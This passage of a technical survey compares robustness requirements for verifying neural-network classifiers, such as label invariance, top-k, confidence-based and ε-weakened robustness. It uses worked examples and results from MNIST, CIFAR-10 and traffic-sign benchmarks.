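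One objection to Zhang and Sun's argument is that real classes are well separated, so the true label rarely changes inside a small ball. They answer that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but it doesn't show that clear images of different classes are within 2/255 of each other.

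If the classes are separated, the distance between them can guide the choice of ε. Let s be the smallest distance between two test inputs with different true classes. If ε is below s, no ball contains a test input from another class, but the balls may still overlap. For example, with an input of class 1 at 0, an input of class 2 at 1.5 and ε = 1, both balls contain 0.75. The classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two inputs.

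Choosing ε below s/2 avoids this conflict, because the balls of different classes are then disjoint. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest test input is correct throughout all of them. A program can compute s by comparing all pairs of test inputs with different labels. However, s depends only on the test images, so it cannot show that a person would give every image in a ball the same label.

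### Certified test inputs and claims about the whole network

Izza and Marques-Silva raised a broader objection in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They argue that certifying selected inputs cannot show that a classifier is robust, because every classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two labels is not robust at some inputs.

Their example is a classifier trained on five numbers. The numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. It classifies all five correctly and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away, so the classifier passes a robustness check at every training point for any ε below about 0.0054, but it isn't robust at the switching point for any positive ε.

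They conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier, and that VNN-COMP results that show networks to be robust are "necessarily incorrect". The first conclusion is right if robustness means a fixed label around every input. They take that meaning from a 2019 definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which requires a guarantee "for any input x". But a VNN-COMP robustness query concerns one region, usually the ball around a particular image. A label change outside that region does not make an "unsat" answer to the query wrong.

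Izza and Marques-Silva also tested global robustness directly. They used a solver on two copies of a network to search for any two inputs within ε of each other that had different labels. For three networks, the solver found such a pair at every ε they tried, down to 0.001, in less than a minute. It timed out on two convolutional networks. The theory predicts such pairs. The query did not require either input to look like a real image.

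Izza and Marques-Silva give good reasons not to treat a test-set percentage as a property of the whole network, even if users care about realistic inputs rather than every point in the input space. Researchers have to infer the distribution of realistic inputs from a tiny sample, unlikely inputs can still occur, and inputs may change after deployment.

The percentage is still a useful estimate for new images from the same source as the test set. If each set of 10,000 test images is a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points for the MNIST network's verified robust accuracy of 95.40%, and about 0.9 points for the CIFAR-10 figure of 35.95%. Neither figure guarantees anything about a particular new image. To get a guarantee for that image, the user has to run the certifier on it, and a sound certifier will not certify an image that is too close to a boundary.

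## Requirements other than one fixed label around one input

Some users may want a classifier that is robust at every input, not just at the test inputs. A continuous classifier that uses two labels on a connected domain cannot meet this requirement strictly for any ε, because every path from one label to the other passes through a tie.

### A strip of ties between the classes

The weak requirement, which allows ties, can hold at every input if a wide enough strip of ties separates the labels, as in Wurm's example. Wurm remarks that only "very artificial functions" have such a strip.

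A strip narrower than 2ε is never wide enough. Suppose class 1 alone has the top score at one point, class 2 alone has the top score at another, and the points are at most 2ε apart. The ball of radius ε around their midpoint contains both points, but no class has a top score at both.

For a strip that is just wide enough at ε = 1, take a classifier with one input x and the scores

f₁(x) = max(0, x − 1),  f₂(x) = max(0, −x − 1).

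Classes 1 and 2 tie on inputs from −1 to 1. Class 1 scores higher above 1, and class 2 scores higher below −1. If x is at least 0, the ball around it contains nothing below −1, so class 1 has the top score throughout the ball, alone or tied. Likewise, if x is at most 0, class 2 has the top score throughout, alone or tied. The weak requirement therefore holds at every input, provided the class may differ from ball to ball.

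Although the strip satisfies the definition, a program still has to return one label inside it. Under the lowest-index rule, the program returns class 1 at −1 and class 2 just below −1, so users can still get a different output after an arbitrarily small change to the input.

### Leaving out uncertain inputs

A more practical approach is to require a fixed label only around inputs where the network is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence by the largest softmax value. Every input with confidence above a threshold κ must have the same label as all inputs within ε of it. Two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary don't count as a failure if both have low confidence.

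To check this, they use two copies of the network, as Izza and Marques-Silva did, and replace softmax with a piecewise linear approximation that the solver Marabou can handle. They tested four small networks on tabular data. For one that predicts credit risk, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For the other three, which predict income, bar exam results and reoffending, they report proofs at thresholds above 0.5.

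Those three results are surprisingly strong. A two-class network, such as the income network, has a confidence above 0.5 at every input where the two classes don't tie. If the proofs cover every threshold above 0.5, then either changing the numerical features never affects the prediction or a wide strip of ties separates the classes. The first explanation seems more likely. If it is right, the proofs partly reflect how little these networks use their numerical inputs.

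A threshold can also be so high that no valid input reaches it, which makes the guarantee empty. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a search for the lowest threshold at which the guarantee holds when up to a given number of bits can change in each numerical feature. On one income dataset, the search returned unreachable thresholds when four or five bits could change.

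Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class in the scores before softmax. They look for the smallest lead δ that guarantees the label stays fixed under the allowed changes to the input. In the toy classifier with classes A, B and C, A leads C by 0.5 at (0.18, 0.24), and a step of length 0.1 reaches the tie between them at (0.24, 0.32). For changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, any lead above 0.5 guarantees that the label A stays fixed, but a lead of exactly 0.5 does not. The leads that give this guarantee therefore have a greatest lower bound of 0.5 but no smallest value, so δ does not exist here.

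Their tool, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on this lead. After three hours, the average gap between its bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. For one MNIST network, it found the exact lead above which blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the middle of an image cannot change the prediction from 2 to 3. The guarantee covers every possible image, including noise, because nobody has a formal description of meaningful images. The required lead may be larger than necessary for real images.

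### Letting similar classes swap places

Some label changes are harmless. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point out that if an image shows two subjects, either label may be correct, so a classifier need not keep the two classes far apart. They define two requirements that allow for such label changes.

Both build on the top-k set, the k classes with the highest scores. Top-k robustness requires this set to stay the same throughout the ball. With k = 1 and no ties, this is label invariance. With k = 2, the first two classes may swap places, but no third class may overtake either of them. Label invariance does not restrict changes in second place, so top-2 robustness is not simply a weaker version of it.

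Relaxed top-K robustness is weaker. It requires that at each point z of the ball, for some k up to a chosen limit K,

top-k set at z = top-k set at the centre.

Label invariance implies this because k can be 1. Affinity robustness also requires the matching set to lie within a group of classes that the user has declared similar.

As written, the formula lets k differ from point to point, whereas the certificate Leino and Fredrikson use fixes one k for the whole ball. Suppose A ranks first, B second and C third at the centre. At one point C overtakes B but A stays first, and at another B overtakes A but C stays third. The first point satisfies the formula with k = 1 and the second with k = 2, but neither value works for both.

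For ten classes, checking top-2 robustness takes 16 pairwise comparisons, two for each of the eight classes outside the top two. Leino and Fredrikson build models that can certify the relaxed properties efficiently, with little extra training overhead. They report that these models certify more inputs correctly and reject fewer than models certified for ordinary robustness.

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, made the same properties available to existing verifiers. They add layers to the network that turn a complicated condition on the scores into a single inequality, which tools such as α,β-CROWN can check. (Their printed top-k formula also compares the top classes with one another, which would produce false counterexamples. Their count of the comparisons shows that they meant only comparisons with classes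 outside the set.)

The table gives their results as percentages of queries, with k or K equal to 2.

| Requirement | MNIST certified | MNIST refuted | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 refuted | CIFAR-10 timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label invariance | 70 | 20 | 72.13 | 14.43 | 13.44 |
| Top-2 | 68.12 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 13.48 | 41.32 |
| Relaxed top-2 | 82.22 | 10 | 51.48 | 9.18 | 39.34 |
| Affinity | 78.88 | 17.78 | 53.11 | 9.51 | 37.38 |

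On MNIST, relaxing the requirement halved the number of counterexamples. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the number of certificates, although every image that meets label invariance also meets the relaxed top-2 requirement. This happened because the relaxed query is harder and timed out about three times as often. A user could avoid losing certificates by checking label invariance first and trying the relaxed query only on the remaining images.

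Affinity robustness is also stricter than some descriptions suggest. In an example where 1, 7 and 9 form a group, Afzal and colleagues write that an image of a 7 may be misclassified as a 1 or a 9. But if K = 2 and 9 is the runner-up at the centre, a change from 7 to 1 violates the formula, because the top two classes are no longer {7, 9}. To allow any change within the group, a user can instead require the label to stay in a fixed set of classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do the reverse and rule out one particular class, so that an image of a dog may be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

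### Requirements on confidence

Afzal and colleagues also define three requirements that use softmax values, written as percentages:

- Relaxed robustness allows a label change if the new label's confidence is below a threshold.
- Strong robustness applies only if the confidence at the centre is high enough. It then requires the label to stay the same and its confidence to stay above a second threshold.
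- Smoothness requires the confidence of the centre's label to stay within a fixed number of percentage points of its value at the centre. It doesn't mention the label, which can still change if the top two classes are close.

Requiring relaxed robustness around every input is the same as the requirement of Athavale and colleagues, except exactly at the threshold. Both rule out any pair of nearby inputs with different labels if at least one has high confidence.

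To avoid exponentials, the check for relaxed robustness uses the difference between the two highest scores. If this difference is below ln 4 (about 1.39), confidence is always below 80%. Certificates based on this test are valid, but with ten classes a reported counterexample could have a confidence as low as 30.8%.

In one ImageNet example, a network labelled a picture "carpenter's kit" with 94.0% confidence. A change of at most 10⁻⁵ per pixel changed the label to "abacus", with 38.23% confidence. The image fails label invariance but passes relaxed robustness at a threshold of 95%.

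The traffic-sign networks from the verification competition did much worse. Of 45 queries, 42 had counterexamples and three timed out. Raising the confidence threshold to 98% didn't change these numbers, so ignoring low-confidence mistakes didn't help. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after a change of at most 5/255 per pixel.

Testing for strong robustness can reveal problems that testing for label invariance does not. For one CIFAR-10 image, the confidence in "ship" fell from 96.17% to 22.21% while the label stayed the same. But strong robustness holds trivially when the centre input doesn't reach the required confidence. Every MNIST query passed at first because no image reached the threshold of about 57%. After the researchers lowered it to 22%, none of the images that reached it passed with a second threshold of 17% or 20%. Nearly 99% of the MNIST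 and traffic-sign queries failed smoothness.

### Allowing a small share of failures

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the ball the network gets wrong. The ε in the name is the tolerated share of failures, written s here to keep it apart from the distance. For real-valued inputs, the requirement is

volume of the points with the true label / volume of the ball > 1 − s.

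A version for several labels counts any label in a chosen set as correct, so that a car may be labelled a truck.

The requirement can hold even when the network misclassifies the centre, because a single point has no volume. For the network RegNetX, 4.18% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 test images met the requirement with s = 0.01 at an ℓ∞ distance of 52.86/255. The network labelled almost all points within that distance of these images correctly.

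Deciding the requirement exactly is PP-complete. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that ask whether at least half of the possible random choices in a fast computation lead to "yes". Huang and colleagues prove hardness by encoding the question of whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. PP contains co-NP, the class for ordinary robustness of ReLU networks under ℓ∞, and researchers generally believe PP is larger. Deciding the requirement exactly is therefore probably even harder than deciding ordinary robustness, but random sampling is enough for an approximate answer.

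For a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet18, the sampling test with s = 0.0001 took about 40 seconds per image on average, compared with 2,971 seconds for a conventional verifier. The weakened requirement was also met at much larger distances. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the verifier usually proved robustness only up to distances below 2/255, while 70% of the tested regions met the weakened requirement with s = 0.001 at 18.49/255.

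The stated error bounds are wrong, however. Huang and colleagues set the probability of wrongly accepting a network to 0.1%, but their formula uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, where p is the probability of success, instead of the square root of p(1 − p). At s = 0.1, their formula gives about 11,800 samples, while the correct one gives about 134,000. With 11,800 samples, the test has about an 18% chance of accepting a network that fails on exactly 10% of the ball. But at s = 0.001, a network with twice the tolerated share of failures would pass less than 1% of the time, so the reported distances are probably about right.

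*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends sampling from one ball to a distribution of inputs. A probabilistic program has to specify this distribution, and the result is only as relevant as the distribution is.

### Returning more than one label

A classifier can also return several labels when their scores are close. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) designed such a rule in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, but for changes to the training data rather than to the input. They wanted the prediction for a given input to remain stable when one training example is removed.

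The inflated argmax is a set of classes that depends on a positive number d. It includes a class if the list of scores is within Euclidean distance d of a list in which that class leads every other by at least d/√2. If only two classes are near the top, it includes the runner-up when that class trails by less than d/√2. Theorem 9 proves that the inflated argmaxes of any two lists of scores less than d apart share at least one class.

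They combined the rule with subbagging, which trains the network many times on random parts of the data and averages the softmax values. On Fashion-MNIST, with d = 0.05 and 1,000 networks each trained on half the data, no test image got a completely different set in any of the 500 removals. The average set contained 1.018 labels. Without subbagging, the inflated argmax barely improved stability, and the answer for at least one test image changed in every trial.

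Theorem 9 also covers input changes, because it applies to any two nearby lists of scores, regardless of why they differ. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list, two inputs less than d/L apart always get overlapping sets. This guarantee holds at every input because the classifier can return sets that overlap with both {1} and {2} between a region with the set {1} and one with the set {2}. A continuous classifier that must choose one of two labels cannot give such a guarantee everywhere. Subbagging does not guarantee the same for input changes, because it limits the effect of one training example but does not bound L.

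The guarantee applies to pairs of inputs. Every point in a ball of radius below d/L has a label set that overlaps with the set at the centre, but two points on opposite sides of the ball can have disjoint sets. If the centre has a single label, every point's set contains that label.

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) argue in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* that overlap is a weak standard, and they compare it with stricter measures. One is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. A classifier that always returns every label gets a perfect score even on this index, so a stability result should also state the average set size.

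### A highway and a river

Leino and Fredrikson discuss highways and rivers in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes. Suppose a similar ten-class classifier takes an image with 3,072 numbers. Let t be the average change in these numbers divided by ε, so that t runs from −1 to 1 across the ℓ∞ ball. The scores are

highway: 4 − t,  river: 3 + t,  each of the other eight classes: 0.

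Highway leads at the centre, and river overtakes it when t passes 0.5. No other class comes close to either of them.

At the centre, the softmax values are 66.0% for highway and 24.3% for river. At t = 1 these are swapped, so the new label never has more than 66.0% confidence. The simplified test based on the lead certifies relaxed robustness only for thresholds above 73.1%.

An attacker can change the label by raising every number by slightly more than ε/2. Random changes almost never alter the label, because they largely cancel out in the average. If each number changes independently and uniformly within its range, the probability of a label change is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶ by Hoeffding's inequality.

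| Requirement | Verdict | What an attacker may still do if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Label invariance | Fails | Change the scores but not the label |
| Top-2 and relaxed top-2 | Hold | Swap the top two classes |
| Affinity, K = 2 | Holds if highway and river share a group | Swap the top two classes if they share a group |
| Relaxed robustness | Holds for thresholds above 66.0% | Cause any mistake with confidence below the threshold |
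| Strong robustness | Fails, unless the centre needs more than 66.0% confidence | Change the label of images with low confidence at the centre |
| Smoothness | Holds only if changes of more than 41.7 points are allowed | Change the label when the top two classes are close |
| ε-weakened robustness | Holds for any practical s | Use any failures that are rare enough |
| Overlapping sets | Holds for the scores at d = 1.5, fails for softmax values at d = 0.05 | Add or remove labels if one label from the centre's set remains |

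ε-weakened robustness gives up the most against an attacker, who searches for failures instead of meeting them by chance. It suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if they resemble the uniform changes in the test.

Relaxed robustness helps only if the system rejects predictions below the threshold. An attacker can then force a rejection but not a confident mistake. Relaxed robustness also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all ten scores by 10 changes no label but lowers the confidence at the centre to 13.8%, and the classifier then meets the requirement at a threshold of 20%. The top-k and affinity requirements don't have this problem because they use only the order of the scores.

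The groups in affinity robustness should contain classes that are harmless to confuse, which are not always the classes that look alike. Confusing a highway with a river may not matter for a rough map of land use. Signs for 80 km/h and 120 km/h look even more alike, but a driving system must not confuse them.
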